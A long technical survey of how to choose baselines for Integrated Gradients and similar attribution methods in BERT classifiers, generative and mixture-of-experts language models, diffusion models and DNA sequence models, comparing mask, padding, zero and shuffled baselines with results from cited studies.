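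Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* builds its baseline by replacing the question and passage tokens with padding and leaving CLS and SEP in place. Because CLS and SEP are the same in the input and the baseline, they get zero attribution even if the model relies on them.

There are a few exceptions and traps:

- The scores are zero only at the embedding layer. Deeper in the network, the CLS position has already taken in information from other words, so it can get a score there.
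- The position and segment embeddings need baselines too. Captum's tutorial also scores the segment embeddings, with a baseline that puts every token in the first segment. Both SEP tokens then appear among the five highest-scored tokens for the end of the answer.
- Seldon's code keeps every special token, including the unknown token. Its film reviews use this token for words outside a list of common ones, so those positions always score zero too.

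### What the model outputs for a blank text

Completeness makes the output on the baseline part of every explanation. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured it for texts made of mask or padding tokens:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Suppose the output for a 100-token review is 3. The attributions add up to 2.93 with the mask baseline but only 1.88 with padding, so padding leaves over a third of the output unexplained. The two baselines barely differ for a one-token text, so an analyst should measure the baseline output at the length of the actual texts.

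An output near zero can still favor one class. If the logit for "positive" is 0.05 and the logit for "negative" is −3, the model strongly favors "positive". It is safer to check the difference between the logits, or whether each class has a probability near 0.5.

Developers can also train the model to be neutral on the baseline. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) did this for a model that classifies molecules. Each batch of 99 training examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 blank ones labeled 1 and 33 blank ones labeled 0. The model learned to output 0.5 for a blank molecule. The same approach should work for text, but it produces a new model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

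### A test with planted shortcuts

It is hard to judge a baseline without knowing which words the model really uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues got around this by planting the answer. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts and let the tokens decide the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- One token decides the label by itself.
- The token counts only if another special token is also present.
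- Two tokens decide the label by their order.

They added these texts to two film-review datasets and a set of comments labeled for toxicity, making each dataset 20% larger. On test texts with planted tokens, models trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. Models trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7%, so they must have relied on the planted tokens.

The researchers then checked how many of the planted tokens came top of the attribution ranking. These are the results for BERT's logits, averaged over the three datasets:

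| Shortcut | Zero | Padding | Mask | Size of the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Token in context | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Ordered pair | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The mask baseline did best of the three on average, although padding beat it in one of the nine tests. Explaining probabilities instead of logits lowered the mask baseline's average from 0.65 to 0.46. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, so poor approximation of the integral doesn't seem to be the main problem.

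With zero embeddings as the baseline, Integrated Gradients had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests, to two decimal places. Normalization would explain this if it cancels the shrinking of the embeddings, because the gradients would then keep the same direction along the path and only grow in size. Every token's score would be multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking wouldn't change.

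The results for an LSTM classifier were very different, averaging 0.88 for zero embeddings, 0.84 for the unknown token and 0.82 for padding. A baseline that works well on one type of network can therefore fail on another.

The plain gradient did much better than any version of Integrated Gradients at finding simple shortcuts in BERT. However, it doesn't show which class a token supports, and its scores don't add up to a difference in output. The experiment trained each model only once, and the planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, so ordinary words might behave differently.

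*DBR* (2025) still uses zero embeddings as the baseline to find shortcut words in text classifiers. It scores each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of the sum of the vector's components, so the low precision described above may not apply. But a length can't be negative, so a word that counts against the label can look like a shortcut towards it.

### Replacing padding with masks

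Enguehard's 2023 experiments give the strongest evidence for masks over padding. The table shows how far the probability of the predicted class fell, on a set of short film-review sentences called SST2, after removing the fifth of the words with the highest Integrated Gradients scores:

| Model | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 |
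| BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 |

The mask baseline also gave better results on two other film-review datasets, so it was better in all nine comparisons. It improved DeepLIFT in all nine as well, for example from 0.053 to 0.170 on DistilBERT, but DeepLIFT still scored well below Integrated Gradients.

Gradient times input can serve as a control because it has no baseline to change. Its result for DistilBERT was 0.112 in both sets of experiments, which suggests that the test stayed the same. But on a second measure, based on the logarithm of the probability, its result on another dataset went from −0.152 to −0.257, so the experiments probably changed what replaced the words as well as the baseline. The probabilities in the table are therefore better evidence of the baseline's effect.

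*Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns against using tests based on masking to compare models, so the table is more useful for comparing the two baselines on one model than for deciding which model is easier to explain.

### Masking one word at a time

Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients masks one token at a time instead of the whole sentence, which can change which tokens rank highest. For "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest", the top fifth of tokens are "junk" and "gr", the first piece of "greasiest", when the whole sentence is masked. When one token is masked at a time, "ea", the next piece of "greasiest", replaces "gr". For "a remarkable 179-minute meditation on the nature of revolution", the top tokens are "remarkable" and "meditation" with either method.

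In this method, by completeness, a word's total score before rescaling is the model's output on the full sentence minus its output with that word masked. An analyst can get the same number more simply by masking the word and rerunning the model, without computing gradients. For a sentence of 25 tokens, this takes 26 model runs instead of 1,250 gradient evaluations at 50 steps per token.

It therefore has the same weakness as removing features one at a time. Take the two small models from earlier, one that needs both of two words and one that needs only one of them:

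| Model | All words masked | One word masked at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Needs only one word | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

Masking one word at a time gives both words a score of zero when either alone would be enough for the prediction, but it distinguishes the two models, which the fully masked baseline can't do.

Changing the baseline from padding to masks made less difference to this method than to ordinary Integrated Gradients. That is some evidence of robustness, but tests that remove words may favor a method that scores words by masking them. The method is also slow, taking about five days on one graphics processor to explain 2,000 long film reviews with BERT or RoBERTa.

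### Paths that stay near real words

Sanyal and Ren took a different approach in 2021, keeping padding as the baseline and changing the path. Their method, Discretized Integrated Gradients, moves from each word towards the baseline in small jumps:

1. Find the words whose embeddings are closest to the current one.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor.
3. Adjust any number in the anchor's embedding that doesn't lie between the current word and the baseline.
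4. Compute the gradient at the adjusted point, then repeat from the anchor.

For example, suppose the current word is (0.8, −0.4, 0.2), the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the anchor is (0.6, −0.5, 0.1). The anchor's second number is too low, because it should lie between −0.4 and 0. With 10 steps, the method replaces it with the value one-tenth of the way from −0.4 to 0, which is −0.36. The new point, (0.6, −0.36, 0.1), is close to a real word and is closer to the baseline than the current word in every dimension.

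The anchor can be either the neighbor that needs the smallest adjustment or the neighbor with the most values already in range. The choice may not matter much. On long film reviews with DistilBERT, the log-probability measure (lower is better) was −0.446 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and −0.878 for the best discretized version. Randomly picking anchors from the whole vocabulary still gave −0.834.

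More steps don't make this method more accurate, because they lengthen the path instead of filling it in. Going from 30 steps to 300 raised the average error in the sum from 4.9% to 11.0%. Three rounds of adding points halfway between the existing ones cut the error to 1.9%.

Sinha Roy and Kundu tried to make the path more regular. Their version first places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then moves each one towards a nearby word. It beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on most measures, but they had also switched the baseline to masks. Their figures for the ordinary method on SST2 match the ones Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Setting them beside Enguehard's results for ordinary Integrated Gradients with masks changes the picture:

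| Model and dataset | Ordinary method, Sinha Roy and Kundu | Their new path, mask | Ordinary method, mask, Enguehard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 0.248 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| BERT, SST2 | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.209 | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.307 |

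The straight line with a mask baseline has the highest score in every row. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate and used different samples of the IMDB reviews, but the new baseline could account for all of the improvement that seemed to come from the new path. The new path also took six times as long for the same number of steps, and its median error in the sum was between 15% and 31% on these datasets.

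### What newer studies found

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) contradicted earlier evidence, up to 2024, which suggested that masks were the best choice for BERT-style models. Their RoBERTa-based model scores a text for agency, or how strongly it expresses the pursuit of goals. They tried zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines on 4,735 tweets, review sentences and personal stories, always keeping the CLS and SEP tokens.

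The mask baseline consistently did worst when the researchers removed or kept the top-scored words, though the differences were small but statistically significant. The other three baselines performed about equally well. The researchers chose zero because the model's output was usually lowest on that baseline. The mask had the smallest error in the sum, with zero close behind, so a more accurate sum again didn't mean a better ranking of words.

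Enguehard also tested RoBERTa, so the type of network alone can't explain the disagreement. The tasks were different, and Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of their scores. The way a test removes words can also change which method scores best, as *Back to the Baseline* shows for a linear model. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

The newer results also give less reason to use a more complicated path. Aghababaei and colleagues found that, with a zero baseline, Sequential Integrated Gradients helped only on texts of up to about 10 tokens, and only on one of two measures. It took 4.7 seconds per text, versus 0.45 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* tested its image method on 500 film reviews for each of four combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did slightly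 better in three, and gradient times input beat both methods in the fourth.

A reasonable start for a new BERT-style classifier is to use the straight-line path and try both mask and zero baselines on a few typical texts, keeping CLS and SEP in place. A baseline is a poor substitute for missing text if the model strongly favors one class on it, or if the attributions still don't sum to roughly the difference between the model's outputs on the text and the baseline after adding more steps. If neither baseline has these problems but they highlight different words, the analyst should report both sets of scores, because there isn't yet enough evidence to prefer one.

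## Choosing a baseline for generative language models

A text classifier gives one output for a whole text, but a generative language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An analyst explaining an answer therefore has to choose which tokens to replace with a baseline and which baseline to use.

Choosing a baseline is harder for generative models than for BERT. Most generative models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the real tokens before it. This training doesn't mask words, so there is usually no mask token to use. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes also list zero embeddings and padding tokens as candidates.

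Padding has a further problem in Qwen models. Their padding token also marks the end of a text, as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Jacobian Scopes*, so the model could process a baseline full of padding as a long series of endings. Llama models have a separate padding token. Most of the experiments below use zero embeddings.

### Which tokens move to the baseline

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we want to explain the last word. When the model predicts "noir", its input contains the English sentence and the first three French words. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this example to show that one attribution method can be used to answer different questions about the same word. If every token can receive attribution, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help the model predict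 what comes next, but most of it goes to "black" if only the English sentence can receive it.

To leave the French words out, the analyst gives them their real embeddings in the baseline, so they score zero although the model still reads them. This also changes the total to divide up. Here are some invented log-probabilities for "noir", which is −0.1 on the full input:

| Tokens that move to the baseline | Log-probability on the baseline | Sum of attributions |
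|---|---|---|
| English sentence and earlier French words | −9.0 | 8.9 |
| English sentence only | −2.1 | 2.0 |

The second total is smaller because "Le chien est" makes "noir" fairly likely even without the English sentence. This total measures what the English sentence adds once the model has written those three words, not the English sentence's influence on the whole translation.

For the whole translation, the analyst can add up the log-probabilities of all the French tokens, holding those tokens fixed. In a deletion test, the analyst should then remove words from the English sentence and recompute this sum for the original translation, because letting the model write a new translation would test something else.

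Nguyen measured how much attribution a model's own words receive. The model, OLMoE, answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. With a zero baseline and all tokens included, the attributions, ignoring signs, divided up as follows:

| Tokens | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat template | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The chat template is the set of markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Much of the template's share went to the token that marks the start of the text. This token often acts as an attention sink, meaning that later positions attend to it heavily even though it carries no content, much as BERT attends to its SEP token.

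Keeping the model's own tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, and on average 56% of the top five tokens stayed in the top five. We should expect some change because the gradients now come from inputs where the start of the answer is intact. Switching between the logit, probability and log-probability of the same token reordered the prompt tokens by a similar amount, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.62.

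These choices matter most when an analyst is trying to explain an error. If a summary contains an invented fact, the words just before it may receive most of the attribution, and the analyst could easily conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The scores show which tokens helped predict the next one, but the analyst probably wants to know what in the document led to the error, which requires holding the summary fixed. The Captum and Inseq libraries typically include the model's own tokens in the attribution, so users should check this setting first.

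### When the model switches experts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In some layers, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. As the input moves from the baseline to the real text, the router can select different experts, which can make the output jump.

A layer with one input, x, shows why this breaks the sum. When x is below 0.5, the router picks expert A, which outputs x. Otherwise it picks expert B, which outputs x + 1. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

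| Router | Output on the baseline | Output on the input | Difference | Attribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses again at each step | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps expert B throughout | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1 however many steps we use. It misses the jump at 0.5 because a jump has no gradient. Keeping expert B throughout makes the score match the change in output, but only because it raises the output on the baseline from 0 to 1. The scores then describe a model that uses expert B even on a blank input, which the real model would not do.

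Nguyen compared the two settings on 60 of the questions. When the router chose experts again at each step, the median gap was 56% of the change in output at 20 steps, 121% at 50 steps and 47% at 200. A gap above 100% means the error was larger than the change the attributions were supposed to explain. When the router kept the experts it had chosen for the real text, the gap fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. It was smaller than in the first setting for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 at 200. Smaller trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, gave similar results.

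For these models, an analyst who sees a large gap should try holding the experts fixed before adding thousands of steps. This may not be enough, since 17% remained.

When the gap is large, the sizes of the scores can't be trusted as shares of the output, but the scores might still rank the right words highest. OLMoE's sums were incomplete, yet its scores beat random rankings for 91% of the tokens explained when Nguyen deleted the top-scored tokens, and for 78% when Nguyen restored them. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did.

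### Too much credit for early tokens

A zero baseline can also distort the ranking of tokens. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 1B a text about a person that mentions "Columbia", and examined why the model might continue with "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia". Integrated Gradients assigned so much attribution to tokens near the start of the text that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

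They then looked at the gradients along the path. About 1% of the way from the baseline, where every embedding is almost zero, the gradients were concentrated on the first few positions. They were also large enough to dominate the average. Further along, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and", and "Columbia" stood out only near the real text. Liu and colleagues blame attention sinks, which dominate when the text contains almost nothing else. Normalization may add to the problem, as it can when BERT's embeddings shrink towards zero.

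This is a single example, and its scoring method could have made the distortion worse. Each token's score was the length of its attribution vector instead of the sum of the vector's components. Large positive and negative components cancel in a sum, but all of them increase the length. The distortion might therefore be smaller for the summed scores that most tutorials use.

One possible remedy is to treat the start token and the chat template like CLS and SEP, keeping their real embeddings in the baseline. The attention sink would then stay intact along the path and receive no attribution. This seems sensible but needs testing, because the other tokens would still pass through the same region near zero.

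### Deletion tests on six models

Liu and colleagues also ran deletion tests on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using two tasks. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a story passage, which is hard to guess without the wider context. The other task asks for the last word of an English translation from German. For 1,000 passages per task, they replaced the top-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct word. A more negative change means the method found more influential tokens.

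They repeated the tests with padding embeddings in place of the deleted tokens. Four of the twelve combinations show the range of results:

| Model and task | Integrated Gradients, zeros | Gradient times input, zeros | Integrated Gradients, padding | Gradient times input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
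| Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and only one step, at the real text, is the same as gradient times input. Any difference between the two methods therefore comes from the other 19 points that Liu and colleagues used on the path. Those points made the ranking worse for Llama-3.2 3B with both kinds of deletion, but made almost no difference for Qwen.

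The Gemma results depend on how the test deletes tokens. When it replaced them with zeros, Integrated Gradients did far worse than gradient times input on Gemma-3 1B, yet had the best average of all the methods tested on the Gemma-3 4B translation task. Both differences disappeared when the test used padding instead. On Gemma-3 1B, even deleting random tokens scored −0.63 with padding, so that version of the test barely separated good rankings from bad ones. The padding results don't show that the large difference found with zeros was an error, but they make it weak evidence about which words the model uses.

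In tests on photographs, baselines seemed to do better when they resembled the replacement pixels. If the same is true for text, Integrated Gradients should have had an advantage here, because its zero baseline matched the zeros used for deletion. Its poor results on the Llama model are therefore a fairly strong reason to be wary of paths that start from a blank text. We can't tell from these results whether another baseline would do better, because the repeat test with padding changed only the deletion method, not the attribution baseline.

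### The mask token in diffusion models

Some generative models, such as masked diffusion models, have a trained mask token. During training, a random share of the tokens in each text is masked, from almost none to almost all, and the model learns to fill them in. To write an answer, it starts with masks and replaces them over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. Steerling-8B works this way within short blocks of text.

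Madsen and colleagues use Steerling's mask embedding as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. They argue that the mask has a meaning learned in training, unlike zeros or padding in an autoregressive model.

The argument is stronger for the baseline than for the path. A heavily masked text is a normal input for this model, though not for BERT. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states the model saw in training, but in training each position held either a mask or a real token, so an embedding halfway between the two is still an out-of-distribution input.

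A mask also hides a word's identity but not its presence. If we mask "not" in "The film was not good", the model's output may reflect both "very" and "not" as possibilities for the hidden word. Comparing the original sentence with the masked one is reasonable, but it differs from comparing the original with "The film was good".

So far, the case for this baseline has not been tested by measurement. Madsen and colleagues give an example of their input attributions, but the four interpretability measures they track as models grow all concern the model's internal concepts. Nguyen measured the gap in the sum on two versions of Steerling. In the base version it fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256, and in the version trained to follow instructions it reached 13% at 2,048. But the only baseline Nguyen names is zero, so these figures don't show how well masks work as a baseline. They do suggest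 that a diffusion model may need far more steps than the 20 to 300 originally recommended.

A fairly simple direct test would check whether attributions from a mask baseline match the measured effects of masking better than attributions from a zero baseline do. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token, which an analyst can measure by masking each token in turn and rerunning the model. The attributions needn't match these changes exactly, even if the mask is an ideal baseline, because the two methods give different scores when words interact.

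### Results that favor Integrated Gradients

Generative models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Datta, Wang and colleagues, found that Integrated Gradients reliably captured how much individual examples influenced a prediction. Later examples generally received higher scores. Methods that don't use gradients showed the same pattern, which suggests that it comes from the model and not from the path between the baseline and the input.

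This is the opposite of the bias towards early tokens in the "Columbia" example. Both results can be right, since one concerns whole examples and the other single tokens. Still, an analyst who finds a strong effect of position in a prompt should reorder the examples and check whether the scores move with them.

*Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process* (2024) proposes that a good method should find the example that is most informative about the task. In a later version, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2025), Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that a simple method worked best, and that larger models were generally harder to interpret with gradient-based methods. The models in the deletion tests had at most about 4 billion parameters, so the results here may not apply to leading models.

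Another kind of evidence comes from using the scores to change a model's behavior. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, explain the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred answer and a worse one. The baseline can be a zero or mask embedding. Their method, GrAInS, then works as follows:

1. Find the three tokens that most favor the preferred answer and the three that most favor the worse one.
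2. Replace each group with the baseline and record how the model's internal activations change.
3. Combine these changes over 50 examples into one direction per layer.
4. Add that direction to the activations while the model writes new answers.

If the attributions pick out the right tokens, the model should improve more than it does with randomly chosen tokens. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text:

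| How the tokens were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 52.81% |
| Plain gradients | 55.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.17% |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.75% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients did best on average with only five steps, although SmoothGrad did slightly better on one of the three tests. A more direct check supported this result, as removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the model favor the preferred answer much more.

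Plain gradients did worse than Integrated Gradients here, but the length of the plain gradient did better in the Llama deletion tests. This may be because GrAInS needs signed scores to separate tokens that favor one answer from tokens that favor the other, and the length of a gradient has no sign. Explaining the difference between two answers may also cancel some of the distortion from a blank baseline, if that distortion affects both answers in the same way.

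The steering results show that the scores can be useful, but not which baseline is best. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution quality can vary with the baseline. For an autoregressive model, it seems wise to use Integrated Gradients when the sign of each score matters, and to compare it with gradient times input. If the two rank the tokens very differently, the difference comes from the rest of the path, and the analyst should look at the gradients near the baseline before trusting the result.

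### Why DeepSHAP is rare here

DeepSHAP doesn't appear to be commonly used for generative language models. The experiments above on OLMoE, on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and with GrAInS all use Integrated Gradients. The main obstacle is probably that DeepSHAP would need many special rules for the models' attention and normalization layers, and for the other layers in many of them that multiply two signals together.

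Mixture-of-experts models would also need a rule for the router. In the example with two experts, DeepLIFT could divide the change in output, 2, by the change in input, 1, and account for the full difference despite the jump. But a real router compares scores for many experts, and each score depends on the token's whole vector, so it is much harder to split up the effect of switching experts.

Nguyen and colleagues reject SHAP for a different reason, which is that it has to run the model on many altered inputs. This applies to sampling-based versions of SHAP, not to DeepSHAP.

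Memory can be a problem for both methods. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations, uses Integrated Gradients on smaller encoder models but not on models with 7 billion or more parameters, because of memory limits. Switching to DeepSHAP wouldn't help, since it has to store neuron values for both the baseline and the input. But the limit depends on the hardware and the length of the text. GrAInS computed its attributions for 50 questions on an 8-billion-parameter model and built its steering directions in about 96 seconds on one 48-gigabyte graphics card.

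### Baselines for internal activations

Researchers also use Integrated Gradients inside a network, to attribute variables in one hidden layer to those in another, as the online post *Interpretability* notes. The baseline is then a set of activations instead of a text. Zero is the easy choice, and it means that a neuron after a ReLU is off, but it has no special meaning for many other activations.

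For example, suppose a later value in the network is the sum of two activations, A and B. On the current text, A is 6 and B is 2. Over ordinary texts, A is almost always 6, and B averages 0:

| Baseline | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 6 | 2 |
| Average activations | 0 | 2 |

With a baseline of zeros, A looks three times as important as B, although A hardly changes. A developer could subtract 6 from A and add 6 to a constant in the next layer without changing the model's outputs, and A's score would then be zero. The digits with shifted pixel values have the same problem.

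Average activations avoid this problem, but they may form a combination that no real text produces. A third option is to record the activations on a second text and use them as the baseline. GrAInS does something similar when it takes the activations for the full prompt and subtracts those for a copy with some tokens replaced. Baseline activations recorded this way come from an actual run of the model, but the analyst still has to choose the second text.

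## Choosing baseline sequences for DNA models

Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA at short patterns called motifs, usually 6 to 10 bases long. Many DNA models read a few hundred or a few thousand bases and predict whether a particular protein binds there, or whether the DNA is open, meaning proteins can reach it. An analyst then computes an attribution score for each base, hoping the highest scores will fall on the motifs the model uses.

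Every position in real DNA holds one of four bases, so there is no natural way to represent an empty position. The analyst has to decide what a sequence without motifs looks like.

### What each baseline keeps

| Baseline | Numbers at each position | What it keeps from the input | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (0, 0, 0, 0) | The length | All the bases |
| Equal mixture | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | The length | All the bases |
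| Expected base frequencies | For example, (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | The length | The order of the bases, and anything unusual about how many of each there are |
| Dinucleotide shuffle | A single 1 and three 0s | The number of each base and of each adjacent pair | Longer patterns, including most motifs |

The original Integrated Gradients experiments used an all-zeros baseline, which is still the default in most software. Shrikumar and colleagues used expected base frequencies in their main DeepLIFT experiments, but also got good results with shuffled sequences. *An interpretable bimodal neural network characterizes the sequence and preexisting chromatin predictors* (2021) uses the equal mixture when applying Integrated Gradients to a model of protein binding. Of these four baselines, only a shuffled sequence could have appeared in the training data.

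The choice affects whether the scores reflect a sequence's overall composition. Suppose a model ignores motifs and simply counts the Gs and Cs. The input has 100 bases, 60 of them G or C, while the expected share is 40%:

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Score for each G or C | Score for each A or T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Expected base frequencies | 40 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 20 |
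| Dinucleotide shuffles | 60 | About 0.4 | About −0.6 | 0 |

Shuffling the input keeps its number of Gs and Cs. If a model responds only to that number, its output is the same for the input and the shuffled baselines, so the scores add up to zero. This helps with finding motifs, because base composition doesn't contribute to the total. But someone who wants to know whether a high share of G and C raised the prediction needs a different baseline, such as one that sets every position to the expected base frequencies.

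### How to make a dinucleotide shuffle

Shuffling single letters keeps the number of each base but changes which bases are next to each other. In human DNA, C followed by G is much rarer than expected from the amounts of C and G. A simple shuffle therefore creates many extra CG pairs, and the model might respond to those. A dinucleotide shuffle avoids this by keeping the counts of all 16 possible pairs.

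One way to make it is to treat the sequence as a walk between four points, labeled A, C, G and T. The sequence GATAAG takes the steps GA, AT, TA, AA and AG. A shuffle is another walk that takes the same steps in a different order:

1. For each base, list the bases that follow it in the original sequence. In GATAAG, the list for A is T, A, G.
2. Shuffle each list, but leave its last entry in place. This prevents the walk from getting stuck before it has used every step.
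3. Start at the original first base and move to the first unused entry in its list.
4. Repeat from the new base until all the lists are empty.

Here the list for A can be T, A, G or A, T, G, which gives GATAAG or GAATAG. Both contain the same five pairs, but only the first contains the motif GATAA. With such a short sequence, half of the shuffles return the original. A sequence of several hundred bases has so many shuffles that this practically never happens. The first and last bases never change, so they always score zero.

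A shuffle can also create a motif by chance. If all four bases are equally common, a given six-base motif appears on either strand in about one in six random sequences of 400 bases. A random sequence of 2,114 bases, BPNet's input length, contains about one copy on average. Like the baselines that already contained one copy of a pattern, these shuffles can reduce the credit given to the motif in the input. Checking the model's outputs on the shuffles is worthwhile because an unusually high output may come from a motif that appeared by chance.

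### A benchmark with known motifs

To compare baselines fairly, researchers need to know where the motifs are. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2021) note in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* that simple simulations insert motifs at random into random DNA, although real motifs often occur together and have preferred positions. They add that the other usual approach, using real DNA, is limited because nobody has a complete list of the motifs that matter.

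They combined the two approaches, starting from regions of open DNA in five types of human cell:

1. Search the open regions for motifs that are more common there than in regions open only in other cell types.
2. Record where these motifs occur in both sets of regions.
3. Make a dinucleotide shuffle of each open region, then put its motifs back in their original positions.
4. For the comparison regions, shuffle a randomly chosen open region and insert the comparison region's own motifs. This gives both sets a similar share of G and C.
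5. Search the finished sequences again for motifs that the shuffling created by chance.

Each sequence was 400 bases long. The comparison sequences contained some of the same motifs, so a model had to learn from the motifs' positions and combinations as well as their presence.

Prakash and colleagues then further trained two existing networks, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, on the simulated data for each cell type. DeepSEA was better at separating open regions from the others. It scored between 0.795 and 0.845, compared with 0.767 to 0.806 for Basset, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

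For each cell type, they explained the logits for the 10,000 training sequences that DeepSEA most confidently classed as open. They ranked the positions in each sequence by absolute score and checked how many of the top positions lay inside motifs. Suppose 20 of a sequence's 400 positions are in motifs, and 8 of the 10 top-ranked positions are among them. Precision is then 8/10, or 0.8, and recall is 8/20, or 0.4. The benchmark computes both at each cutoff in the ranking and summarizes them as the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking of this sequence would get an area of about 0.05, the fraction of its positions that are in motifs.

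The main findings about baselines were:

- DeepLIFT with several dinucleotide shuffles consistently beat DeepLIFT with all zeros or expected base frequencies.
- More shuffles gave better results, but the gains tapered off after 20.
- The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between the Rescale and RevealCancel rules. Using RevealCancel in the last layers helped slightly on Basset and made little difference on DeepSEA.

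DeepLIFT did best overall, followed by in silico mutagenesis, which changes each base to the other three in turn and records the average effect. Mutagenesis takes 1,200 extra model runs for a 400-base sequence, so DeepLIFT with 20 shuffles also needs much less computation.

This is good evidence for shuffled baselines, but the simulation may favor them. Prakash and colleagues generated everything outside the motifs by dinucleotide shuffling, the same method they used to make the best baselines. Motifs are therefore the main difference between a simulated input and its shuffles. Real DNA has other features that shuffling destroys, such as long repeats, and a model might respond to some of them.

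The ranking also assumes that the network uses every motif in the sequence. A network could correctly ignore a motif, for example one that lacks a partner it needs. An accurate attribution would then be close to zero, and the benchmark would count it as a mistake. Prakash and colleagues suggest this may be one reason in silico mutagenesis came second.

### A test with measured binding sites

An earlier study, *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* (Phuycharoen, Zarrineh and colleagues, 2020), used no simulated DNA. It examined MEIS proteins, which bind DNA in several tissues of the mouse embryo. Another protein, HOXA2, strengthens this binding in some of the tissues but is absent from one of them. The researchers trained networks to predict where MEIS binding is weaker in the tissue without HOXA2. If the attributions were right, the highest scores should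 often fall on HOXA2's binding sites.

Integrated Gradients did consistently better with 10 real DNA regions as baselines than with all zeros when checked against two laboratory measurements of HOXA2 binding that were not used in training. The 10 regions came from enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, and had no detected MEIS binding.

The result supports using baselines that look like real DNA, and unlike the later benchmark, it doesn't depend on shuffled sequences. However, Phuycharoen and colleagues didn't compare real regions with shuffles, so the result doesn't show whether real regions are better. Real enhancers may also share motifs with the input, and those motifs could then receive less credit.

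Explaining logits instead of probabilities, as Shrikumar and colleagues advise, also improved the results significantly. Lerma and Lucas, however, prefer probabilities.

### Where Integrated Gradients has trouble

In the simulated benchmark, Integrated Gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input, the simpler method it was meant to improve on. This happened even though Prakash and colleagues gave it 20 shuffled baselines, the same number that worked well for DeepLIFT.

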